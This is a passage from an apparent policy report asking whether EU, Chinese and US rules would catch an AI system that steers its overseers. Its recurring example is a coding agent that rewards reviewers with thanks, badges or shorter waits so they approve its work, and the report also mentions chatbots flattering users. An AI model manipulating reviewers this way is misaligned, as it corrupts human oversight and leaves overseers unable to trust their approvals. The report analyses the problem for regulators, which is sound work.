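| Thanks her after every approval and never after a rejection | No | Yes |
| Gives her a badge for every ten approvals | No | Yes |
| Thanks her after some approvals, at random | Yes | Yes |
| Thanks her at random moments, whatever she has decided | Yes | No |

The clause would have missed the first two schedules, which favour approval, and caught the last one, which doesn't, because it was written for a different problem. Restricting unpredictable rewards makes sense if the aim is to prevent compulsive use, and the draft also covered encouragement to use the chatbot more, which fits that aim. A rule against steering would instead have to restrict rewards that favour one decision regardless of whether it is right.

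A rule like that would need exceptions, since a maths tutor should be free to praise correct answers. A fairly simple rule for overseers could bar the system under review, and the company that sells it, from making an overseer's rewards depend on approval. Less obvious rewards, such as a shorter wait after approving, would be harder to write a rule for because some delays after a rejection are unavoidable.

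### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules also focus on chatbots that form relationships with people. In December 2025, its internet regulator released draft rules aimed at addiction and other psychological harms from AI that engages in "emotional interaction" (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Five agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and they took effect on 15 July.

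According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, China's draft rules mainly covered services offered to the public in mainland China and excluded companies' internal use. Under those terms, a coding agent used only within a company would have been exempt, even if it rewarded its reviewers with warm thanks.

Separate Chinese measures, issued on 20 March 2026, may be more relevant. They require organisations whose AI work poses ethical risks to set up ethics committees and carry out reviews. Latham & Watkins report that certain high-risk work affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs an expert review. A project to build an agent that influenced its reviewers might need one, but a developer whose agent had learned to do this by accident might not think to ask for a review.

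### The states' suits against OpenAI

American states are also using older consumer protection laws against chatbot makers. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They say the chatbot then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety testing (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

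OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. It also said it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, so the allegations may all concern earlier events. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media has found that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

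The courts have not yet ruled on these claims. Under similar pressure, Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, and promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram.

If the states win, developers will have a strong financial reason to make chatbots less flattering, which could also help people who use them at work. But the suits are based on harm to the public and on what OpenAI told its customers. A company whose coding agent had steered its reviewers would first have to discover the steering, and would then more likely have to rely on its contract with the developer.

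### Where the law already requires independent judgement

The AI Act requires independent human judgement in one area. When a high-risk system identifies someone from biometric data such as a face, Article 14 forbids acting on the match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. This is similar to the independent second reading that radiologists use.

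But two people who separately confirm a match can both be lenient if, over months, the same system has made it easier for them to say yes.
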